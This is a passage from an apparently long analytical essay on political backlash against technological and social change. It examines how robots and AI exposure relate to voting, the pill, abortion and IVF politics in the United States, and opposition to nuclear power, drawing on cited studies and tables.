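These voting patterns do not show what exposed voters were thinking. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall (2017) explain support for the radical right in terms of social status. They argue that as well-paid factory jobs disappeared, society came to value hard work less and knowledge and enterprise more. According to Anelli and colleagues' summary, Gidron and Hall found that the relative status of less educated men declined between the late 1980s and 2014, and that how people viewed their own status helped predict whether they supported the radical right.

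If status is what matters, people may turn to the radical right without losing their jobs. Thomas Kurer (2020) argued that the populist right appeals particularly to workers who still have routine jobs but feel they are losing social status. A check in the working paper is consistent with this. When Anelli and colleagues measured exposure to robots by people's current jobs, leaving out everyone without one, more exposed people were still more likely to vote for the radical right. Status threat is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2021 paper controls for it and still finds an effect of robots, although a few survey questions can measure status only roughly.

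Misplaced blame could explain why the anger turned towards immigrants and trade. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey, interviewers asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Yet workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and want less immigration. This held after controlling for education, income, party, ethnocentrism, local immigration and competition from imports.

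The same pattern appeared among workers whom foreign producers can hardly replace, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Since these workers have little economic reason to fear imports, their opposition to trade looks like misplaced blame. The test is less convincing for immigration, because immigrants do work as restaurant servers.

The survey also separated past automation from future risk. People still working in occupations that machines had already changed greatly were no more hostile to immigration than others, and were somewhat friendlier to trade. Presumably many of them had kept their jobs because they worked well with the machines. People whose jobs were still at risk were more hostile, which fits Kurer's argument that fear of decline matters as much as loss.

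Anelli and colleagues describe a more direct example, an experiment in which Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2019) asked people to choose which workers a company should lay off. Participants chose more immigrants when the company was replacing workers with machines than when it was "restructuring".

Many people knew about automation. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54, in which 35 per cent gave technology as a reason they were not working and 32 per cent gave jobs going overseas. In a 2017 survey, 58 per cent of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines. People objected to automation when an interviewer asked about it, but they may rarely have thought of it unprompted, and politicians gave them little reason to. Clinton was the only main presidential candidate in 2016 to acknowledge the problem, and her campaign's website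 mentioned it just six times.

### What people do when they learn about automation

If workers blame immigrants only because they overlook the robots, telling them about the robots should change their minds. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested the effect of such information in three experiments. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, reports that learning about their own risk corrected people's views of the threat to American jobs but did not change their policy preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade.

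Ladreit ran a similar experiment with 2,977 Americans in 2022. Everyone read a short news article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. One version gave no reason, and in another the company was replacing the workers with machines. On average, naming machines as the cause did not change support for retraining, financial help, taxes on firms, regulation, tariffs or limits on immigration. Readers of the automation version worried more about American jobs in general but not about their own, and they were more likely to think the company was justified.

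When the article gave no cause, people who said they had once lost a job to robots or foreign competition supported tariffs and immigration limits more than other readers did. The difference disappeared when the article named automation as the cause. We would expect this pattern if people were misplacing blame, and this group matters most to the theory. But the result comes from one subgroup in a survey that took most people about seven minutes, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

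Other experiments suggest that people react less to machines than to foreigners. Ladreit describes one by Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in which layoffs caused by trade produced strong demand for protection, while layoffs caused by automation had fairly small effects. In another, Wu (2022) found that reading about automation did not change average support for limits on trade or immigration, but increased support for restricting companies' use of new technology.

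Zhang's results are evidence against the idea that people misplace blame simply out of ignorance. They are a weak objection to the voting studies, though, because reading about a risk is very different from losing a job or watching a town decline for a decade. Information may also come too late to influence people who have already settled on a party and an explanation.

Many workers gain from new technology, which is another reason not to expect a general revolt. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) studied computers in British workplaces. Anelli and colleagues, summarising an early version of that research, report that educated workers in computer-heavy industries became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. The workers who lost out were more likely to support the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, though the data on them were too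 limited for firm conclusions. The same technology can therefore bring votes to both an established party and its radical rival, and national opinion about the technology may hardly change.

### A reaction without organised opposition

The four dates used to place a case are hard to apply here because no sizeable movement organised against robots, so there is no opposition lag or policy lag to calculate. Industrial robots were first used in 1961 and were widely adopted in European manufacturing some time after the mid-1990s. The parties that gained votes wanted to restrict immigration, trade and European integration. Under the definition given earlier, their campaigns were a backlash against those things, and robots were one of several causes.

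The reaction came late if one counts from 1961, but these studies don't show whether people waited years before reacting. Anelli and colleagues counted the robots each country added in the two years before an election, and Frey and colleagues counted those added between 2011 and 2015. Both found that recent robots changed votes. Neither tested whether robots installed ten or twenty years earlier still affected votes, so the effect could have been fairly quick but missed by anyone looking for protests against machines.

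### Exposure to AI and actual votes

Several researchers have now repeated the voting analysis for AI instead of robots. Their results conflict, perhaps partly because AI and robots affect different people. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, whereas AI can do many of the tasks that graduates do in office jobs. The American think tank Brookings (2026) calculated that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. It attributes this to where particular occupations are concentrated, not to ideology.

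Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, found the opposite of the robot effect. They used millions of job advertisements to measure demand for AI-related workers in each American county, and compared the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in this demand raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. They think moderate voters rewarded the governing party for a strong local economy, and that AI jobs attracted graduates, who lean Democratic.

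This study measures where companies were hiring people for AI work, so it provides little evidence about places where AI takes jobs away. Also, because the Democrats held the presidency at the time, a single election cannot show whether AI hiring helps the left or whichever party is in office.

Two European studies disagree on whether exposure to AI increases support for the radical right. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* covers 26 countries and finds more support for radical-right parties among workers whose tasks overlap with what AI patents describe. Blaming migration and losing trust in politics seem to explain the link, much as they did for robots. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that workers in western Europe who are more exposed to AI support the mainstream right more, and both the populist right and the left less.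 It suggests this is because these workers expect AI to raise their pay.

The two may disagree because "exposure" covers different experiences. AI may let a lawyer take on more clients and leave a translator with none, yet both count as highly exposed. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* therefore separately measures how well AI complements a person's work, and finds that exposure and complementarity both affect support for right-wing populist parties. Timing also limits the 26-country study, whose survey waves began in 2016 and were largely complete before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The study shows how people in certain occupations voted, but little about how they reacted to using generative AI or losing work to it.

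*From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) has a better design for this question because it follows the same British people from 2017 to 2024. Inglese compared graduates from fields that lead to more and less exposed jobs, before and after ChatGPT's release. On two of three measures of exposure, the more exposed graduates became slightly more supportive of redistribution, by about 0.02 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of exposure. One measure showed a gain of about one percentage point for Labour, and none showed a gain for the radical-right party Reform UK. These effects are small and inconsistent, and they rest on less than two years of data after the release. They give no sign yet that exposed graduates are following factory workers to the radical right.

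Which parties voters turn to later will depend partly on what the parties offer. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred concerned AI and work. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2 per cent were for investment and wider adoption, 21.8 per cent for regulation or restriction, 20.6 per cent for training and only 2.3 per cent for compensating workers.

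The radical left called most clearly for restrictions. Radical-right parties, like the mainstream right, mostly supported adoption, even though many of their voters have jobs at risk of automation. Chueri and Törnberg point out that radical-right parties have an incentive to turn insecurity about AI into their familiar complaints about immigration, national decline and disloyal elites. If they succeed, people who lose work to AI could vote for parties that support its wider adoption.

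## The contraceptive pill, legal abortion and the religious right

Unlike robots, the contraceptive pill was followed by large organised movements in the United States. These movements opposed legal abortion and equal rights for women, but few of their members wanted to ban the pill itself.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that by 1965, 41 per cent of married women under 30 who used contraception were taking it. Most young single women had to wait until the late 1960s or early 1970s, when changes in state law let them get it without a parent's consent.

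In 1972 Congress sent the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), which would have written equal legal rights for the sexes into the constitution, to the states for ratification. In January 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in Roe v. Wade that women had a constitutional right to an abortion until the fetus could survive outside the womb. Conservative strategists and the Baptist minister Jerry Falwell founded the Moral Majority in 1979 to bring conservative Protestants into politics. The ERA expired in June 1982, three states short of the 38 it needed. In June 2022 the court overturned Roe, which allowed states to ban abortion again.

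### What the pill changed

In most states in the early 1960s, a doctor could not legally prescribe the pill to an unmarried, childless woman under 21 without her parents' consent. States dropped this rule at different times, mostly for reasons unrelated to contraception. The government was drafting 18-year-old men to fight in Vietnam, though they could not vote until 21. Pressure over this led legislatures to lower the age of legal adulthood, which gave 18-year-old women the right to consent to their own medical treatment.

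Economists have used these dates as a natural experiment. They compare how women's lives changed in states that opened access early with how they changed over the same years in states that had not yet done so:

effect of access = change in early states − change in later states

Suppose the share of graduates who married before 23 fell from 45 to 38 per cent in an early state and from 45 to 40 per cent in a later one. Something that affected the whole country must explain the shared five-point fall. The extra two-point fall in the early state is the estimated effect of the pill.

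Goldin and Katz applied this method to 60,714 female graduates born between 1935 and 1957. Bailey's *More Power to the Pill* (2006) extended it to women at all levels of education and defined early access as legal access before age 21.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of early access | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate married before 23 | About 2 points lower, from an average of 41%; about 3 points lower if access began by 17 | Goldin and Katz |
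| First birth before 22, among mothers | 14 to 18% less likely | Bailey |
| In the labour force at 26 to 30 | About 4 points higher, from an average of 58% | Bailey |
| Hours of paid work a year at 26 to 30 | At least 68 more, from an average of 819 | Bailey |
| Total number of children | No clear effect | Bailey |

The pill seems to have changed when women had children more than how many they had. Two of Bailey's checks support this. Early access to the pill had no effect on births before 19, which mostly began with pregnancies at ages the new laws did not cover. It also had no effect on paid work among women who had a child before 22 anyway.

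These effects are real but modest. Between 1970 and 1990, the share of women aged 16 to 30 in the labour force rose by 20 percentage points, and Bailey attributes three of those points to early access. That estimate excludes any effect of getting the pill at 21 or later. Goldin and Katz calculate that access for minors accounts for 24 to 37 per cent of the fall in early marriage from graduates born in the 1940s to those born in the early 1950s.

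Women were 10 per cent of first-year law students in 1970 and 36 per cent in 1980. Goldin and Katz make a larger claim about careers than about marriage, estimating that the pill could account for most of the growth in the share of female graduates working as doctors or lawyers. This estimate is much less secure than the one for marriage because it compares women born in different years rather than women in different states, and feminism and laws against sex discrimination reached the same generation at about the same time as the pill.

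#### The pill or abortion?

Abortion became legal in five states in 1970 and nationwide in 1973, just as young single women were getting access to the pill. The effects of abortion and the pill are hard to separate in Goldin and Katz's results. When they added a measure of how common abortion was in each state, the pill's effect on early marriage shrank to about one percentage point and was no longer statistically significant. When they also allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend, the pill's effect returned and abortion's effect disappeared.

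The two studies also differ on some of the legal dates. California opened access in 1968 according to Goldin and Katz, but in 1972 according to Bailey. For Arkansas, the dates are 1970 and 1960, respectively.

In *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* and a later version published in 2017, the economist Caitlin Myers re-examined the evidence and concluded that the pill probably changed young women's sexual behaviour, but that abortion did far more to let them postpone marriage and motherhood. Abortion also aroused much more organised opposition than the pill did, so if Myers is right, the opponents of abortion had correctly identified what was changing family life.

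#### Women who stood to lose

Goldin and Katz also built a simple model of the marriage market in which the pill leaves some women worse off. Before the pill, a woman training for a long career had to avoid sex or risk a pregnancy, and many men would not wait for her to finish. With the pill, she could marry later, and her earnings made her a more attractive partner. Women who would not have had careers either way now faced more competition, and some of them made worse matches. Goldin and Katz did not measure these losses, but their model shows how a technology can harm women who never use it. The women who lose out in the model resemble many of those who later joined the campaigns against abortion and the ERA.

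### Who organised against abortion

Catholic bishops organised first, almost six years before Roe. They were alarmed by changes in state abortion law, according to *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (Greenhouse and Siegel, 2011). In 1967 states began to pass laws that let committees of doctors approve an abortion on grounds such as health, rape or the risk of birth defects. Twelve states had done so by 1970, and four others went further and allowed abortion early in pregnancy without restriction.

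In April 1967 the US Catholic bishops heard that campaigns to loosen abortion laws had spread from 12 states to 31 since the previous September. They set aside $50,000 for a national effort against these laws, which their officials used to start building the National Right to Life Committee. The campaign was effective. Reform bills failed in 12 states in 1971 and 1972. New York's legislature voted in 1972 to restore the state's old abortion ban, but the governor vetoed the bill.

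Opponents won these victories while public opinion was moving against them. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 1972, 64 per cent of Americans and 56 per cent of Catholics said that a woman and her doctor alone should decide on an abortion. But the opponents were better organised, and the issue mattered much more to them than to most of the people who disagreed.

#### Luker's interviews in California

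For *Abortion and the Politics of Motherhood* (1984), the sociologist Kristin Luker interviewed about 200 activists on both sides in California to find out what made people care so much about abortion. Most women who campaigned for abortion rights had degrees, paid jobs and small families, while most who campaigned against abortion were religious, usually Catholic, and were housewives with larger families. The two groups were about the same age, so this was not the clash of generations that Norris and Inglehart describe.

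Luker concluded that the two sides were arguing partly about the standing of motherhood. A woman with a career needed control over when she had children, because an unplanned pregnancy could end the career she had worked for. A woman who had made motherhood her life's work found the same demand insulting, because it treated pregnancy as an obstacle that sensible women removed. That implied raising children was one option among several, and perhaps not the most impressive one. This is an unusually clear example of a status threat, since her household income need not have changed.

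The activists also sincerely disagreed about whether a fetus is a person. Luker argued that women's lives had made one answer or the other seem obvious to them, not that the disagreement was a disguise for self-interest. The interviews cannot show whether the women's lives shaped their beliefs or the beliefs came first. Women who already believed that abortion was murder may have been more likely to choose large families and stay at home. Housewives may also have had more time to volunteer than other opponents of abortion.

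#### Mansbridge on the Equal Rights Amendment

The campaign against the ERA drew on similar feelings. Its leader, Phyllis Schlafly, was a Catholic activist who had previously written mainly about communism and defence. She told housewives that the amendment would take away their legal right to a husband's support and expose their daughters to conscription.

Jane Mansbridge, who later co-wrote a definition of backlash with Shames, studied the amendment's defeat in *Why We Lost the ERA* (1986). She had campaigned for the amendment in Illinois, but concluded that it would have changed little in the short run, because courts and legislatures were already removing most laws that discriminated by sex. Both sides exaggerated its effects. Supporters insisted that it would send women into combat on equal terms with men, which frightened many people who liked equality in principle.

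In the average survey, 57 per cent of Americans supported the ERA and 32 per cent opposed it. Mansbridge found that this majority approved of equal rights in the abstract but was much less keen on changing what men and women did. Since many state legislators risked little by voting no, an organised minority could defeat the amendment by blocking it in a few states.

Homemakers had practical reasons to worry, as divorce was becoming more common and a divorced wife who had never had a job could end up poor. Mansbridge also pointed to lost prestige. As well-educated women took paid work, staying at home came to look like what women did when they lacked better prospects. The ERA gave homemakers something they could vote down, although it had not caused their loss of prestige and defeating it could not reverse that loss.

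In November 1977, a women's conference in Houston endorsed the ERA, abortion rights and gay rights, while Schlafly's allies held a rival rally in the city that drew about 15,000 people. Schlafly later said the conference had doomed the amendment by showing television viewers that feminism was outside the mainstream. The dates don't support this, because Indiana, the last state to ratify before the deadline, had done so in January 1977, ten months earlier.

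#### Evangelicals arrive late

Conservative Protestants took much longer to join the campaign against abortion. In 1971 the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, called for laws allowing abortion after rape or incest, for severe fetal deformity, or where the pregnancy was likely to damage the mother's physical or mental health. It repeated this position in 1974, a year after Roe. Many Southern Baptists regarded abortion as a Catholic issue and disliked helping bishops write laws. A few northern evangelicals objected to the ruling.

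Greenhouse and Siegel report that *Conservative Digest*, a magazine founded by the fundraiser Richard Viguerie, referred explicitly to abortion only three times in its first eight months, in 1975, but raised the subject in almost every issue in 1979. That year Viguerie and another strategist, Paul Weyrich, encouraged Falwell to set up the Moral Majority. Weyrich proposed making abortion its central issue because it could divide the Democrats, who had many Catholic voters.

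In the late 1970s the tax authorities tried to remove tax exemptions from Christian private schools that did not admit enough black pupils. Weyrich later said that this, rather than abortion, had brought evangelicals into politics. He had tried for years to interest them in abortion, school prayer and the ERA, and "utterly failed" until the government threatened their schools. Ed Dobson, a former associate of Falwell, could not remember abortion coming up when the founders discussed why they should organise.

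These are organisers' recollections, and they explain how a few leaders came together better than they explain why millions followed. Evangelical writers were by then treating abortion, feminism, gay rights and sex education as one attack on the family, so a follower could join over any of these issues. Still, the order of events fits Bishin and colleagues' account of a dormant grievance quite well. The pill had been common for more than a decade and abortion had been legal nationally for six years, but southern evangelicals did not organise against abortion in large numbers until leaders had another reason to mobilise them.

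### Did the Supreme Court cause the backlash?

In the most familiar account, the judges caused the conflict by taking the decision away from voters. Klarman (2011) argues in *Courts, Social Change, and Political Backlash* that Roe "generated a politically potent right-to-life movement". He compares the ruling with others that provoked resistance, such as the 1954 ban on racial segregation in schools.

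Klarman's main reason is that the court passed over a popular compromise. About 60 per cent of Americans wanted a woman and her doctor to decide in the first three months of pregnancy, but only 28 per cent wanted this in the next three. Roe protected the right to abortion in both periods. The judges could have protected it only in the first three months, or struck down only the strictest laws, such as the Texas law that allowed abortion solely to save the woman's life. Klarman thinks they misjudged the public because they belonged to a highly educated elite that was far more comfortable with abortion. Roe was also front-page news across the country, so it drew attention to an issue that people in many states had been able to ignore.

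Greenhouse and Siegel answer that the conflict was already well under way before the court ruled. The Church had a national organisation against abortion by 1967, and the parties were already using the issue. President Richard Nixon's advisers saw opposition to abortion as a way to win Catholics from the Democrats. In 1972 Nixon's supporters called his opponent, George McGovern, the candidate of "amnesty, abortion and acid", a phrase that tied abortion to draft evasion and drugs. McGovern had refused to support a commitment to abortion rights at his party's convention.

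Greenhouse and Siegel also doubt that a narrower ruling would have prevented the backlash, because the Church had fought even the limited laws of 1967. This is a good argument about committed opponents, who thought abortion at ten weeks was as wrong as abortion at twenty, but it is less convincing about everyone else. Klarman's compromise would have appealed to people in the middle, which might have made it harder for the committed opponents to recruit them. The law professor Randy Beck made a related point in a reply to Greenhouse and Siegel. According to UFFL, an anti-abortion association of academics, he showed that each draft of the Roe opinion went further than the one before.

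Luker's interviews provide some of the best evidence that Roe v. Wade drew people into the anti-abortion movement. More of the anti-abortion activists she interviewed had joined in 1973 than in any other year, and nearly all of those recruits said they had decided to act as soon as they heard about the ruling. Earlier activists in California had mostly been Catholic professionals, while the newcomers were mainly housewives who had never been involved in politics.

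But the two sides became entrenched only some time after Roe, and for reasons that went beyond the ruling. Several southern newspapers accepted or even welcomed the decision. Ziegler, in *Beyond Backlash*, agrees that it intensified the conflict and made it national, but found that activists on opposite sides were still negotiating over shared solutions in the following decade.

Roe therefore enlarged a movement that already existed. It cannot explain why the bishops organised in 1967, why reform stalled in 1971 or why southern evangelicals waited until the end of the decade. Lawyers have nevertheless taken the court-centred account seriously. Franklin (2016) notes that when the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, the dissenting judges cited Roe, but the majority and the couples who brought the case did not.

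### Politicians divided before voters

In 1972, 68 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats wanted to leave the decision to have an abortion to a woman and her doctor. Ronald Reagan had signed California's liberal abortion law as governor in 1967. When he ran for president in 1980, his party's platform promised judges who respected "the sanctity of innocent human life".

The political scientist Greg Adams (1997) measured when the parties switched positions on abortion, using votes in Congress from 1973 to 1994 to track politicians and the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, to track the public. Greenhouse and Siegel report these results alongside those of other polls.

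| Period | In Congress | Among voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 to 1978 | Both parties split, with little difference between them | Republicans slightly more in favour of abortion rights |
| 1979 to mid-1980s | Republicans begin to vote against abortion more often than Democrats, and the gap widens | Little difference |
| Late 1980s | Parties far apart | Democrats become more in favour of abortion rights than Republicans |
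| Early 1990s | About 80% of Democratic votes for abortion rights, about 80% of Republican votes against | Gap now consistent, and growing |

Politicians began to divide about ten years before their voters did. Adams concluded that the public had followed cues from political elites, as people gradually learned which party shared their view. It is less likely that angry voters pushed the parties apart, because for most of the 1980s there was no gap between ordinary Republicans and Democrats for politicians to respond to.

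The order of events doesn't prove that politicians acted on their own. Activists on both sides worked hard to get their candidates nominated, and a group too small to show up in a national survey could influence a primary. Greenhouse and Siegel also stress that the influence ran in both directions, since Republican strategists were responding to Catholics who had already mobilised.

Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman (2006) followed the same people over several years and found that those who cared a lot about abortion tended to change party to fit their views, while those who cared less but knew where the parties stood often changed their views on abortion to fit their party.

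### In vitro fertilisation: a longer wait

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a treatment in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. They usually create more embryos than they need and freeze or discard the rest. For anyone who believes that life begins at conception, this raises much the same objection as abortion.

The first baby conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. More than 45 years later, in February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under an 1872 state law on the wrongful death of a minor. Three couples had sued after a hospital patient wandered into a storage room and dropped their embryos on the floor. Several Alabama clinics stopped treatment, because an ordinary accident could now lead to a lawsuit over a child's death.

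The reaction to the ruling was much faster than the reaction to IVF had been. Republicans controlled Alabama's legislature and most of them opposed abortion, but within three weeks they passed a law that protected clinics and doctors from lawsuits and prosecution over damaged embryos. Donald Trump, then running for president, urged them to act quickly. The law did not say whether an embryo is a child, so legislators could protect IVF without giving up the principle that it is.

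In June 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution against IVF as doctors usually practise it. The resolution called on members to use only reproductive technologies that respect the embryo's right to life and asked for government restraints on the rest, but it did not demand a complete ban on IVF. A month earlier, Gallup had found that 82 per cent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, while 49 per cent said the same of destroying leftover embryos.

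IVF took decades to become common, so this should not be called a 46-year opposition lag. Even in the early 2000s, IVF babies were only about 1 per cent of American births. Other opponents also acted much sooner. Anti-abortion activists tried to stop the first American IVF clinic before it opened in Virginia in 1980, Louisiana banned the deliberate destruction of viable IVF embryos in 1986, and the Vatican condemned the procedure in 1987. The largest Protestant denomination opposed IVF only after its members had been using it for decades. By then, so many patients were grateful for IVF that politicians who agreed with the premise of the ruling would not accept its consequences.

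### Technology, law and social change

The opposition lag depends heavily on which change and which opponents one chooses.

| Change | Common from | Opponents organised | Opposition lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive pill | About 1965 among married women | No mass campaign for a ban | None to measure |
| Legal abortion, opposed by Catholics | 1973 nationally | 1967 | About −6 years |
| Legal abortion, opposed by southern evangelicals | 1973 nationally | About 1979 | About 6 years |
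| IVF, opposed by Southern Baptists | Very roughly 2000 to 2005 | 2024 | About 20 years |

The policy lag is not very informative for abortion, because most states still had their old bans when the bishops began to organise. Counting from Roe makes more sense. Congress first barred most federal funding of abortions in 1976, three years after the ruling, but opponents took 49 years to get Roe overturned.

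The movements fought over legal rights and the standing of mothers, wives and churches. The pill was one of several things that had unsettled these, but very little of the backlash was a reaction to the pill itself. Doctors had been performing abortions, legally or not, for generations before the law changed between 1967 and 1973, and the ERA involved no technology at all. If Bailey's estimates are about right, early access to the pill produced roughly a seventh of the rise in young women's paid work after 1970. Without the pill, most of what upset the opponents would probably still have happened, but more slowly.

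Bailey's data also contain slight evidence of resistance to contraception itself. Of the 24 state characteristics Bailey tested, only the share of Catholics predicted when young women got legal access to the pill. A state whose Catholic share was ten percentage points higher than another's changed its rules about half a year later than the other. One result in 24 could easily be chance, though it fits what is known about Catholic lobbying at the time.

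In 1968 the papal letter *Humanae Vitae* reaffirmed the Catholic Church's prohibition of contraception, including the pill, and many Catholics, including priests, openly objected. Faced with this dissent, American bishops increasingly treated opposition to abortion, rather than opposition to contraception, as the mark of a faithful Catholic. Many of the anti-abortion activists Luker studied also disapproved of the pill, but the National Right to Life Committee took no position on contraception, since opposing it would have driven away Protestant allies.

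By then it was probably too late to ban the pill in any case. Around 85 per cent of American women born in 1948 used it at some point. Later disputes mostly concerned who had to pay for contraception and whether religious employers could refuse to cover it. When the Supreme Court overturned Roe in 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested reconsidering the 1965 ruling that had established a right to contraception, but no other justice joined him. A year later the FDA approved a daily contraceptive pill for sale without a prescription for the first time.

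## Nuclear power and the opposition to new reactors

Nuclear power did much less than robots or the pill to change people's work, family life or social standing. But it is the best-measured case of public opposition slowing a technology, because governments and industry bodies recorded which large reactors companies ordered, cancelled, finished and closed. Opponents mostly feared accidents, radiation and nuclear waste.

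### From the first orders to Germany's last closures

The Soviet Union first fed nuclear power into an electricity grid in 1954, and Britain opened the first full-scale nuclear power station in 1956. Brookings' *Three Strikes and Out?* (2016) dates the American boom from 1963, when a New Jersey electricity company ordered a commercial-scale plant from General Electric. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), American electricity companies had ordered 70 gigawatts, roughly the output of 70 large reactors, before their first full-scale plants were running and anyone knew what the plants would actually cost.

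Local groups had fought individual reactors since the late 1950s, and in the 1970s they grew into national movements. In February 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The following year Austrians voted very narrowly against opening a finished reactor.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though little radiation escaped. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The German government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors only months earlier, but after Fukushima it closed eight of them and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The last three shut in April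 2023, slightly late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The backlash against nuclear power was not delayed. By the end of 1974, when the campaigner Ralph Nader brought American opponents together at a national conference, only about 14 per cent of the nuclear capacity on utilities' books had a licence to operate. The opposition lag was therefore zero or negative. The policy lag was about two years, counting from that conference to 1976, when California stopped approving sites for new reactors. Opponents could act early because every reactor needed a site and a licence, so people knew about it years before it ran.

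### Orders fell before Three Mile Island

The US Energy Information Administration (1983), in *Nuclear Plant Cancellations*, counted orders and cancellations year by year.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 to 1982 | 0 | 40 |

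Orders collapsed in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, and utilities made 52 of these 100 cancellations by the end of 1978. Koomey and Hultman (*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, 2011) put the share of cancellations before 1979 at about 40 per cent because they also count those made after 1982. They add that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

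So the accident did not end the boom. The opposition might have, since it was already active in 1974, but its effect has to be separated from the effects of safety regulation and of high costs combined with weak demand.

### Opposition, regulation and cost

The Energy Information Administration also collected the utilities' reasons for the 100 cancellations, from the utilities or from regulators' written decisions. Most cancellations had more than one reason.

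| Reason | Reactors affected |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other sources of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused permission | 6 |

Before 1973 the industry expected peak demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year, which would double it in a decade. Then the Arab oil embargo raised energy prices and set off a recession. In the second half of 1974 utilities postponed about half of their nuclear projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. American utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand, but Koomey and Hultman calculate that they had 35 per cent more in 1975. Interest rates later reached about 20 per cent, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing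 for years.

Over the same decade, utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Weak demand doesn't explain this difference. Reactors cost more and took longer to build, and their final price was harder to predict. The industry was partly to blame, since builders often started work with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

Regulation made these problems worse. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator issued no operating licences for ten months and required an approved evacuation plan before a plant could open. Utilities never gave regulation as the only reason for a cancellation, but a new rule could force a builder to redo finished work while interest on the loans accumulated. Some of the rules addressed real defects that engineers had found only once reactors were running.

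Public opposition hardly appears in the utilities' list, apart from some of the six state refusals. But it could have contributed to the other reasons by prompting stricter rules or keeping projects in court. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that reactors cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Environmentalists at the time worried much less about coal, so this suggests that opposition raised the cost of reactors. Other differences between states could also explain the result. California's earthquakes, for example, matter more to reactor design than to coal plant design.

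The American evidence suggests that high costs and weak demand ended new orders, and that opposition and regulation made the remaining reactors slower and more expensive to finish. Nobody has convincingly measured how much opposition contributed on its own.

### Why similar movements had different results

France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States all planned large nuclear programmes in the early 1970s, and each had a sizeable anti-nuclear movement. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the four in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He argued that the movements' results depended less on how aggrieved people were than on how easily outsiders could influence decisions, through parties, parliament or public hearings, and how well the government could carry out its decisions.

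| Country | Access for outsiders | Government's power to carry out plans | Main forms of opposition | Result by the early 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Poor | Strong | Demonstrations, some of them violent | Programme nearly intact |
| West Germany | Poor | Weak | Site occupations, demonstrations, lawsuits | Long delays |
| Sweden | Good | Strong | Party politics, a referendum | A limit of 12 reactors and a promise to close them |
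| United States | Good | Weak | Licensing hearings, lawsuits, state ballots | Delays and higher costs, but no national decision |

In France, a state-owned company built the reactors under a government plan, and local councils and courts could do little to stop it. When tens of thousands of people marched on the Creys-Malville reactor in 1977, a police grenade killed one of them, and construction continued. West German ministers were not much more welcoming to opponents, but the regional states issued the licences and judges could suspend them. A court in Freiburg suspended the licence for the Wyhl reactor in 1977.

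American opponents could take part in licensing hearings and then sue. They seldom won outright, but delay alone was expensive for a private utility paying interest. In Sweden an anti-nuclear party led the government from 1976. After a referendum in 1980, parliament let the industry finish 12 reactors and promised to close them all by 2010, a deadline it later dropped.

Kitschelt's explanation of tactics is persuasive, since people who can get a hearing have less reason to occupy a building site. His explanation of results is harder to test because each of the four combinations has only one country. France also had little coal or oil of its own, which gave its governments another reason to persist, and the American slump had the economic causes already described. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Felix Kolb examined 18 rich countries in the period before Chernobyl.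 He found that political institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions among elites and whether the movement's goal was achievable.

Shutting out opponents of nuclear power had a slower effect in West Germany. They helped found the Green party in 1980, which entered the federal government in 1998. A 2002 law committed Germany to phasing out nuclear power, nine years before the Fukushima accident.

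### Accidents as triggers

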